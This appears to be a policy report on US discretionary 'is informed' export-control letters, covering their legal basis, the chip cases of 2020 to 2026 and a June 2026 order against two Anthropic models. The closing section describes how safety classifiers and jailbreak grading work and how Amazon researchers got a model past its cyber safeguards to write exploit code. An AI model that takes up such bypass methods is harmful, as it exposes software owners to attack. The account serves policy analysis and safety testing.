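# Discretionary export-control orders as a precedent for reviewing AI models before release

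## What are catch-all controls and "is informed" letters?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian items that also have military uses. It does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which have been based on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) since 2018. Most of these rules rely on published lists. One of the few exceptions lets an official tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for something no published rule restricts.

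On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter to the AI developer Anthropic, restricting foreign access to two of its models. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before their release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of such models and so resorts to blunt tools. Officials could decide case by case which models the government examines or holds back, or they could apply criteria fixed in advance. The better choice depends on how well developers can predict each kind of rule, how open each is to favouritism, and how easily a developer can get around it.

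### Lists and catch-alls

A list-based control applies to specified items. The Commerce Control List sorts items into ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, and describes them largely by technical characteristics. An exporter classifies its product and checks the destination to learn whether it needs a licence. The descriptions can be very exact. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, for example, a NAND flash memory chip counts as "advanced-node" if it has 128 layers or more.

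A catch-all control requires a licence because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, even if the item is on no control list. It can cover ordinary items, such as a pump or a mid-range computer, that are unlisted but could still be useful to a weapons programme. Over 95 percent of US exports were unlisted in 2000, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a talk by a Commerce Department export policy analyst.

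The United States first applied catch-all controls to nuclear uses, in the early 1980s. The end of the Cold War then led Washington to shorten its control lists. Nilsson put the number of individual licences processed at 175,000 in 1980 and under 13,000 in 1999. Around the time of the Gulf War, however, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level civilian items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles, something that shorter lists would have made easier.

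The White House responded in December 1990 with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals and extended the nuclear approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, so that an exporter would need a licence for any proposed export that might be related to them. It also added civil and criminal penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. The same announcement promised exporters faster and more predictable licensing, with a presumption of approval. The government would thus restrict fewer items by listing them, and in exchange the catch-all would let it control unlisted items based on the circumstances of the export.

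The catch-all controls in Part 744 of the EAR have since expanded beyond weapons of mass destruction to cover military end uses in a number of countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added support for foreign military intelligence, under ECRA. The method now extends to imports as well. Under eCFR's *"Is-informed" notices*, BIS may tell an importer of certain hardware for internet-connected vehicles that it needs a specific authorisation for a given activity.

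### What an exporter has to know

Catch-all controls put the first duty on the exporter. The oldest example, § 744.2(a) of the EAR, requires a company to get a licence before sending any item subject to the EAR to most countries if it knows that someone will use the item, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosive work.

BIS's rules define "know" broadly. The definition covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, as well as awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who has a bad feeling about a customer and therefore avoids asking questions has knowledge in the legal sense. BIS publishes "red flags" to help companies spot such cases, and Nilsson gave the example of a small bakery that orders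 a high-performance computer.

A competent front company is harder to spot than the bakery, and the evidence that would expose it is often in intelligence files that exporters cannot read. Nilsson recounted that when the controls first came in, exporters complained that they could not tell which users and uses worried the government. The government responded with the "informed" process. An exporter could ask about a proposed sale and get a letter back, or learn of the concern while the government processed its licence application.

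"Is informed" letters started as a service to industry, meant to make a vague duty more predictable, though they now have a reputation as a weapon. The regulation that developed around them lets BIS send one without being asked.

### How a notice works

BIS lists nine paragraphs of Part 744 under which it can "inform" someone that they need a licence. They cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses; certain activities of US persons; certain cameras; entities acting against US security or foreign policy interests; microprocessors for military use; military end uses generally; and military-intelligence end uses. Their wording is similar, but the differences matter.

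Section 744.2(b) of the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* is a good model. It lets BIS tell a person, either by specific notice to that person or by amending the regulations for everyone, that they need a licence for a specific export or for sending specified items to a certain end user. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give specific notice. That post is fairly junior for so large a power, two levels below the Under Secretary who runs BIS.

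The notice can be oral, but a written notice signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary must follow within two working days. The version for military end uses, in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, also lets a designee sign. The June 2026 letter cited a still looser paragraph, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, § 744.22. That paragraph names no official and has no clause on oral notice.

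Before sending a notice, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to, or be diverted to, a use the section covers. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable", and it does not require BIS to find that the exporter has done anything wrong or to show the exporter its evidence. But the risk must be of a use named in the section. Under § 744.22, that means military-intelligence use in, or by the military-intelligence bodies of, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a handful of embargoed countries. BIS therefore has very wide discretion over how much evidence is enough but, on paper, much less over what that evidence must show.

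An individual notice binds only the company that receives it. A competitor selling the same product to the same customer has no new duty under the letter, though it may still have one if it "knows" about the forbidden use. A company cannot treat silence from BIS as clearance, since the nuclear and military end-use sections both provide that the absence of a notice excuses nobody from the general prohibition.

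The duty starts as soon as the exporter receives notice, which can come by phone. BIS (2008) amended § 744.1 so that an exporter whose goods are already on the way must stop and obtain a licence before going any further, even if the shipment was lawful when it left.

An "is informed" letter typically sets out which items or activities now need a licence, how to apply, and how BIS will review applications, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks*. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence risks administrative or criminal penalties. The maximum criminal penalty under ECRA is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, twenty years in prison. In guidance of July 2024, BIS described three milder kinds of warning: "supplier list" letters, "red flag" letters and Project Guardian requests. BIS uses these to ask a company to look harder at a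 customer or to stop dealing with it voluntarily, but they do not create a licence requirement.

The public has no chance to comment first. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted functions under ECRA from those requirements and from the act's usual route to judicial review. A practical argument for the exemption is that a comment period would warn the suspect customer, who could then buy through somebody else. That argument is strong when the target is a hidden procurement network, but much weaker when the target is a well-known product that the government considers dangerous in itself. Congress seems to have recognized some such difference, since it asked for notice and comment in the process for identifying "emerging and foundational"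 technologies to control.

The notice paragraphs in §§ 744.2, 744.21 and 744.22 set no expiry date and no date for reconsideration. Under § 744.21, a foreign entity on BIS's public Military End-User List can petition for removal and receive a written decision, but the section provides no similar procedure for an American company that has received a private letter. In practice, a letter lapses when BIS withdraws it or a published rule replaces it. Replacement by a rule is common, judging by Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which describes the letters as frequent precursors to broader public restrictions. A recipient can also seek relief by applying for a licence.

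### The ordinary licence application

Many more officials review a licence application. According to Nilsson, Commerce refers cases to other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence agencies take part in many of them. An executive order of December 1995 sets out the procedure, and Part 750 of the EAR requires the departments to resolve a case or send it to the President within 90 days. Disagreements can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank from the departments decide by majority vote.

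The reviewers also have criteria to work from. For nuclear end uses, eCFR gives nine factors, among them:

- whether the item suits the stated use, and the use suits the buyer
- how significant the item is for nuclear purposes
- what assurances the buyer has given
- whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement
- the importing country's record on non-proliferation

No comparable procedure governs the decision to send a letter. In 2000, Nilsson mentioned an interagency review behind the "informed" process but added that the process was not codified. The regulations by then included the power to give notice but not the interagency step, and the current notice paragraphs still do not require that step. Commerce may well consult other departments in a given case, but it breaks no rule in Part 744 if it does not. The rules for BIS's own public lists are stricter. For example, BIS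 can add a name to the Military End-User List only after a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury has decided on it.

One department can impose the licence requirement in an afternoon, but a company that wants a licence must wait weeks or months while several departments consider its application. If the requirement falls under § 744.22, BIS also reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The letter formally imposes a licence requirement, not a ban, but the difference is small for a company whose customers use its service every day.

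### Export, release and deemed export

All of this bites only if there is an export, and US law gives that word a broad meaning.

The simplest kind of export is sending something out of the country, including electronically. A firm that emails unpublished design data to a plant abroad has exported the data, and BIS gives the electronic transmission of non-public data as an example of an export. Under one exception, in § 734.18, a company that stores unclassified technology on a foreign server has not exported it if the data has end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and the server is not in certain restricted countries.

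A "release" happens when a foreign person comes to understand technology or source code. Under § 734.15, BIS recognises a release when an inspection reveals the technology or source code, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. For example, a release occurs if a visiting foreign engineer examines a machine on a factory floor closely enough to learn how to build one, but not if the engineer only glances at the casing, which doesn't reveal how to build it.

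A deemed export is a release inside the United States. If a company in California briefs a French employee on controlled technology, the law treats the briefing as an export to France. BIS assigns the export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. It covers "technology" and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form a computer runs.

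A restriction on deemed exports can apply to an AI developer's own research staff, many of whom are foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the June order covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. There is also legal doubt about whether using a model involves a release. A person who types a question into a model and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that exchange a release.

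### The European version

The European Union also has a catch-all control in Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, its law on dual-use exports. The competent national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing an individual exporter that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for military goods that left a member state without authorisation.

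In the United States, an exporter's knowledge of a forbidden use is enough to trigger the licence requirement. In the EU, an exporter that is aware of such a use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also impose a duty on exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. The EU system leaves more of the judgment to officials but gives honest exporters an answer sooner. It also spreads the power across 27 governments, and a government that imposes a requirement on an unlisted item is expected to share the relevant information with the others where appropriate.

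### Fixed, discretionary and mixed triggers

Under export law, a duty can thus begin in three ways, and each has a counterpart in proposals for reviewing AI models before release.

A fixed criterion is a trigger that the government sets out in advance, such as the 128-layer threshold for memory chips. For AI, the usual candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model or the model's score on a specified test. Anyone with the facts can apply a fixed criterion and should get the same answer as the regulator.

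A discretionary trigger depends on an official's judgment of the particular case. The "is informed" letter is a nearly pure example, since the duty does not exist until the official acts. The knowledge test is harder to classify. It also requires judgment, but the exporter must judge first, at its own risk, and the government may later disagree.

A mixed trigger combines a fixed criterion with a power to add or remove cases by judgment. Section 744.21 works this way for China. Its general prohibition covers only the items in a published supplement, but its notice paragraph lets BIS require a licence for a specific export of any item. A similar AI rule might set a computing threshold but let officials review a smaller model that worries them or exempt a larger one that does not. Whether such a rule works more like a fixed or a discretionary one depends on how often officials use that power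 and what they have to show when they use it.

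## What did the letters do before they reached AI models?

BIS does not publish its "is informed" letters, and there is no public count of them. The known record comes from companies' disclosures to investors, reporters who saw or heard about letters, and a penalty case in which BIS described one, so it is weighted towards large listed companies. In November 2022 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) had to use its oversight powers under ECRA to request the letters, partly to check whether BIS was applying its restrictions fairly across the market.

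Most of the known letters concern semiconductors, an industry where a few companies control much of the supply. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, buy much of their equipment from three American toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. BIS can cut a Chinese factory off from most American tools by writing to those three companies.

### The chip letters of 2020 to 2024

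On September 25, 2020, BIS wrote to suppliers of SMIC, China's largest foundry, telling them they now needed licences to send the company certain equipment because BIS saw an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Earlier that year, the Commerce Department had told companies that they did not need such licences, according to *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*, a Reuters report carried by Fox Business. SMIC denied any link to the Chinese military and said it had received no official notice.

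The toolmakers reported only modest effects. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (2020), executives said that US rules had affected shipments to a large Chinese foundry. They had therefore lowered their revenue guidance for the next quarter to about $3.3 billion, but they did not say how large the cut was. KLA wrote in its fiscal 2022 annual report that the China licensing rules, including those on SMIC, had not significantly affected its operations.

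On December 18, twelve weeks after the letter, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, its public list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. The letter had covered certain items and bound only its recipients, while the listing covered everything subject to the EAR and bound every exporter. Even so, BIS denied less than 1 percent of licence applications for SMIC and the telecoms company Huawei in a six-month period spanning 2020 and 2021, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That rate does not reflect delays, and Applied Materials was still waiting in January 2021 for licences it had requested in late 2020.

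BIS wrote to the toolmakers again in July 2022. It had previously restricted tools for making chips at 10 nm or below, and it now raised the threshold to 14 nm, according to Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022). TechNode's *US further tightens China's access to chipmaking equipment* (2022) dates the notices to the two weeks before July 29. Lam Research (2022) told investors that its guidance already reflected the change and again declined to quantify its effect.

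Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models, came next. On August 26 the government told the company that it needed a licence to send its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, "effective immediately", according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The restriction also covered Russia, and its stated purpose was to limit both countries' military capabilities (Fortune, 2022). Two days earlier, Nvidia had given investors a sales outlook that included about $400 million in potential Chinese sales now at risk. Nvidia would lose those sales only if customers turned down its alternative products or the government refused licences (finanzen.at, 2022). AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also received a letter but expected no material effect.

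Both sets of letters became published rules on October 7, 2022, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It replaced private instructions with technical descriptions that applied to everyone, and it added new restrictions on supercomputers and foreign-made items. The rule seems to have cost the toolmakers more than the letters did. Applied Materials forecast that the rule would reduce its fiscal 2023 revenue by up to $2.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). S&P Global reported that the company also expected the rule to reduce its sales by about $400 million in the quarter then under way.

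The next major letter went to a foreign company, Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips at 7 nm or below of the kind used for AI, starting on November 11. A few weeks earlier, TSMC had told the department that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei AI processor. About nine weeks after the order took effect, in mid-January 2025, BIS published a rule requiring all foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouches for it.

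From 2020 to 2024, BIS used letters as the first stage of a public control. A senior Commerce official described this as the general practice (Freifeld and Alper, 2022, *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool*). The practice changed in 2025.

### The letters of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the published limits for China. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence anyway, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS in effect set a fixed technical criterion but told only selected companies about it. On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

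Nvidia (2025) forecast charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion because it reused some materials. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had confirmed the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308 chip. AMD forecast charges of up to $800 million and booked roughly that amount in the following quarter.

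In July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). In August it began to grant licences under a deal that gave Washington a share of the revenue. The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials now applied it differently. In January 2026, nine months after BIS had judged the H20 too risky to sell freely, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20. Exporters had to meet conditions on domestic supply, customer security and independent testing.

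BIS sent two more groups of letters in late May 2025. One went to Cadence, Synopsys and the German company Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software. The other went to American exporters of ethane, a component of natural gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics. BIS again cited the risk of military use in China. Synopsys withdrew its financial guidance. Enterprise Products, a pipeline company, asked for emergency permission to ship three cargoes totalling about 2.2 million barrels, and BIS told the company in early June that it intended to refuse. Later that month BIS let tankers load ethane and sail to China but not unload it there. On July 2 it withdrew both groups of letters.

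In April 2026, BIS again restricted chip tools, ordering several companies in letters to stop sending certain equipment to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed the plants might make China's most advanced chips. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard, noted that the Trump administration had used such letters fairly often without always turning them into regulations.

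| Recipients and date | Stated risk or aim | Notice allowed | Loss reported | What became of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's suppliers, September 2020 | Military use in China | None | Lam lowered its guidance but gave no sum | Public listing of SMIC after 12 weeks |
| Toolmakers, July 2022 | Advanced chipmaking in China | Not disclosed | Lam included the effect in its guidance but gave no sum | Published rule after 10 to 12 weeks |
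| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | Military use in China and Russia | None | Nvidia: about $400 million of sales at risk (forecast). AMD: nothing material | Published rule after 6 weeks |
| TSMC, November 2024 | Advanced AI chips reaching restricted Chinese users | In force from November 11 | No separate sum | Published rule after about 9 weeks |
| Nvidia (H20) and AMD (MI308), April 2025 | Use in a Chinese supercomputer | None | Nvidia: up to $5.5 billion forecast, $4.5 billion booked. AMD: up to $800 million forecast, about the same booked | Requirement kept, but licences granted from August 2025 |
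| Chip-design software firms, May 2025 | Military use in China | None | Synopsys withdrew its guidance but gave no sum | Withdrawn on July 2, 2025 |
| Ethane exporters, May 2025 | Military use in China | None | Three cargoes held up, no sum | Withdrawn on July 2, 2025 |
| Hua Hong's suppliers, April 2026 | Advanced chipmaking in China | Not disclosed | Possibly billions in sales, according to an unnamed source | No rule when Reuters reported the letters |

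### How recipients and their rivals reacted

A letter can stop a company's shipments before the company has worked out what the letter covers. Nvidia's 2022 notice threatened its sales, and the company warned that it could also delay development of the H100 and force Nvidia to move some operations out of China. Nvidia asked for exemptions for its own engineering work, and the government later gave it a temporary authorisation that ran to March 2023.

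A company that receives a letter has fewer people to ask about its meaning than one subject to a published rule, whose definitions its lawyers can compare with other firms' readings. In July 2022, an analyst asked Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, whether the new limit covered memory chips. He replied that, to the best of the company's understanding, it concerned foundries. Another analyst asked whether it applied to foreign companies' factories in China as well as Chinese ones, and Archer said Lam would assume for now that it covered all such activity below 14 nm. This is mild evidence that Lam was being cautious, since the wider reading may have been correct. Synopsys went further in 2025 and told staff in China to halt sales and take no new orders while it waited for clarification, according to an internal memo that Reuters reported.

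Published rules can make companies over-cautious too. After the October 2022 rule, which also restricted what Americans could do for certain Chinese chip plants, Lam asked its US employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. A broad restriction that takes effect overnight is the more likely cause of such caution, and BIS can impose one by letter or by published rule.

Companies that receive no letter gain an advantage over rivals that do, regardless of how dangerous their products are. In September 2022, Freifeld and Alper named Intel and the start-up Cerebras as companies targeting the same market as Nvidia and AMD, and noted that a published rule might extend the restrictions to such firms. The planned rule might also cover servers containing the A100, which companies such as Dell sold. The October rule dealt with this problem among American companies within six weeks.

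The letters could do less about foreign competitors. Nvidia warned in its filings that customers in China might turn to suppliers based in China, Europe and Israel. Clete Willems, a former Trump administration trade official, argued in 2022 that coordination with allies should favour broad regulations over one-off letters, since other governments can copy a regulation. An allied government that wants to match a private letter first has to learn its terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the action against Hua Hong in the 2026 letters but said it would have no effect unless it also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

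Shareholders often learn of a letter several days late. Nvidia disclosed its August 2022 notice five days after receiving it, and its shares fell 6.56 percent in after-hours trading. In April 2025 it took six days to disclose a notice, and its shares fell about 6 percent. Lam's executives left the July 2022 restriction out of their prepared remarks to investors, and it came up only because an analyst asked about export controls. News of the Hua Hong case came from unnamed sources. Lam's shares closed down 3.1 percent that Tuesday, KLA's 4.7 percent and Applied Materials' 5.8 percent.

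The letters are not published as rules are, but securities law makes companies disclose some of them. A listed company generally has to tell its investors about an order that could cost it billions. A private company has no such duty, and a listed one may say nothing about a letter whose effect it considers immaterial, so the letters that have become public are probably the ones that cost companies a lot of money.

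### What a breach costs

BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) spells out what its three milder notices involve:

- A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that may be diverting goods. BIS began sending these in March 2024, using commercial trade data to identify firms that were passing sensitive items to Russia.
- In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company or university to watch for a particular buyer or for enquiries about a particular item, to refuse or at least suspend the order, and to call the local enforcement office.
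- A "red flag" letter warns that a customer may already have broken the rules by passing on the same type of item.

Companies would be unwise to treat Guardian requests and red flag letters as optional. BIS regards either one as notice of a high probability of a violation, which is enough to establish knowledge in the legal sense. If a company ships without resolving the doubt, BIS counts that against it in any later enforcement case. BIS gives credit to a company that cooperates with a Guardian request, even in an unrelated case.

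Breaching an "is informed" letter carries the same penalties as breaching a published rule. The best-documented case is the one Applied Materials settled in February 2026. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes it in detail, drawing on the company's internal emails. Applied made ion implanters, machines used in chip production, at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. SMIC, a major customer, had bought 180 Applied tools of various kinds for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, and most of them had needed no licence.

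In the spring of 2020, Applied began planning for restrictions on customers such as SMIC. It would partly build the implanters in Gloucester, ship them to South Korea with the remaining parts, and have a subsidiary finish and test them there. Its compliance staff believed that this work would make the machines foreign products, not subject to US rules. Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on September 21, four days before BIS sent the letter.

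The letter made Applied hurry. The day after it arrived, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company did apply for licences, but it feared that SMIC would switch to foreign suppliers while the applications were pending. In January 2021, another internal message described competitors "knocking on their door" with offers to deliver at once. Applied put its annual sales of implanters to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million, and the total cost of losing SMIC as a customer at more than $1 billion a year.

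The first machine built in this way reached SMIC in March 2021. Applied's staff had relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. BIS later rejected this theory. In its view, machines that Applied had begun to build in Massachusetts, with nearly all their parts shipped from there, were still American after assembly in South Korea. Applied admitted the conduct and attributed it to a misunderstanding of the regulations (Applied Materials, 2026).

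Applied paid $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the equipment and the most that ECRA allows for civil violations on this scale. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called it the second-highest penalty the bureau had ever imposed. Applied also had to carry out two internal audits, and BIS suspended a three-year ban on its exports on condition that the company complied.

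However, only one of the 56 charges rested on the letter, for an attempted shipment of equipment worth about $3.9 million on November 8, 2020. The other 55 concerned conduct after BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List. If each charge contributed twice the value of its goods to the fine, the charge based on the letter accounts for about $7.8 million, or 3 percent. The case confirms that BIS will punish a breach of a letter, but the case would have been almost as large without the letter, and the punishment came more than five years after it was sent.

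### The case for speed

Defenders of the letters point to their speed. BIS can stop a shipment while officials are still drafting a rule, before a buyer has time to stock up. This argument fits chips well, because a buyer can order thousands in advance and keep them for years.

The 2022 letters allow a rough test. Nvidia received its notice on August 26, exactly six weeks before BIS issued the rule on October 7. If Nvidia's $400 million of expected Chinese sales had been spread evenly over the quarter, about $185 million of chips would have shipped to China in those six weeks without the letter. The figure might well have been higher, since customers who expected a ban would have hurried to place orders, and they had good reason to expect one. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing new limits on chipmaking tools, and by early September the US Chamber of Commerce was telling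 its members that rules on chips and tools were coming.

The gap was longer for the toolmakers, between ten and twelve weeks. The letters probably prevented some sales here too, but the amount is hard to judge because Lam refused to give a figure.

A letter mainly saves the time officials would need to draft general language and agree on it with other departments. The usual explanation, that letters bypass a lengthy rule-writing process, is only partly right, because BIS does not have to wait for public comment on its rules either. It issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public commented. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect on the day of publication.

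Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Disagreement between departments can delay a useful control for months, but it can also expose a mistake. In 2022, BIS could have kept much of the speed of a letter by publishing a short rule on the A100 and H100 immediately and leaving the rest of the package for October. That rule would have bound Nvidia's competitors from the first day.

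The 2022 letters are fairly defensible as emergency measures because they covered a short gap before a public rule replaced them. The same is true of the SMIC and TSMC letters. The defence is much weaker for the H20 order, because the government told Nvidia within a week that the requirement would last indefinitely. A company can plan around a temporary order that a public rule will soon replace, but Nvidia's order had no end date, and officials relaxed it three months later.

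### Were the letters bargaining chips?

Critics accuse the government of using export controls as leverage in trade talks. The withdrawals of July 2025 are the best evidence for this.

In May 2025 the United States and China agreed to a truce in their tariff war, but American officials soon complained that China was holding back rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, BIS sent the letters on chip-design software and ethane. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would lift measures it had imposed over rare earths as China approved their export. BIS withdrew the letters on July 2.

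BIS's stated reason for the letters was a risk of military use in China, but it published nothing to suggest that this risk had changed between May and July. That reason is especially hard to support for ethane, which is mainly used to make plastics, and BIS published no evidence of a military buyer. Lutnick had also tied the removal of such measures directly to Chinese concessions. For these two groups of letters, the criticism looks correct.

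The government could reply that rare earths are themselves a security concern, since weapons makers need them, and that a president may use trade restrictions to protect their supply. That may be good policy, but the military end-use section is about where the exported item will go, not about getting a trading partner to release something else. An exporter that had read the section and knew its own customers could not have predicted such a letter or done anything to get it lifted.

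The H20 case is less clear. The government sent that notice in April, before the trade truce, and gave a specific technical reason for it. Fortune reported that the later decision to allow sales was part of the truce, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that the controls would push China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. Officials may have come to agree with him. The January 2026 rule gives this reading some support, because the government justified easing controls by a general policy goal, American leadership in AI, and applied the rule to every company that met its conditions. Even so, officials who had called the risk unacceptable in April were willing to discuss it with China by July.

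The earlier letters do not fit the criticism. BIS followed its letters about SMIC, the toolmakers, Nvidia and AMD, and TSMC with broader public restrictions, and a government that planned to trade these controls away would have had little reason to extend them to every exporter. The Hua Hong letters could support either view, because they went out shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing and might have either given him leverage or soured the meeting.

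The government can also bargain with published rules. In November 2025, as part of another truce with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed parties. But BIS had to announce that suspension publicly, and it applied to every exporter at once, whereas BIS can withdraw a letter just by writing to the recipient again.

By mid-2026 BIS also seemed to be relying less on its public Entity List. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that BIS had added no names to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. The truce may explain some of that, because a new listing would publicly affront Beijing. During the same period, BIS imposed its restrictions on Hua Hong by private letter.

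## What happened when a letter restricted two AI models in June 2026?

BIS's letter to Anthropic soon became public because the company's customers lost access to the product the same evening. The public record is therefore fuller than for any of the chip letters. Both sides made statements, officials and company insiders told reporters about their phone calls, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, as Harvard Law Review noted. The government has not published its technical evidence.

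### The models and their release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

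Many reports write only "Mythos", which can also mean Claude Mythos Preview, an older model that the June order did not cover. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), Anthropic announced that model in April but shared it only with trusted partners because it considered the model too good at finding unknown software flaws for general release.

The April model had already brought export controls into the discussion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that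 the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls around that time. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the June 9 release date several times and met no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but it did not mention an approval.

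### How Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the main model when a request or an answer looks harmful. Cybersecurity is hard for them because a programmer checking her own code and a thief studying a bank's code may type much the same words. Anthropic therefore set its classifiers to block ambiguous requests and many that were probably innocent, which it calls a "safety margin". It made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users complained.

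People can still trick a classifier with an unusual prompt, called a jailbreak. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches into the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not make any model immune. By June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

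Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix whatever was wrong with it.

### The order of June 12

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the administration about the bypass on Thursday, June 11. Senior officials met at the White House the next morning. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with people on both sides. Officials asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. Over three calls, they urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable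 5 voluntarily. Amodei thought they had misunderstood the problem and argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a general one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not accept this. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

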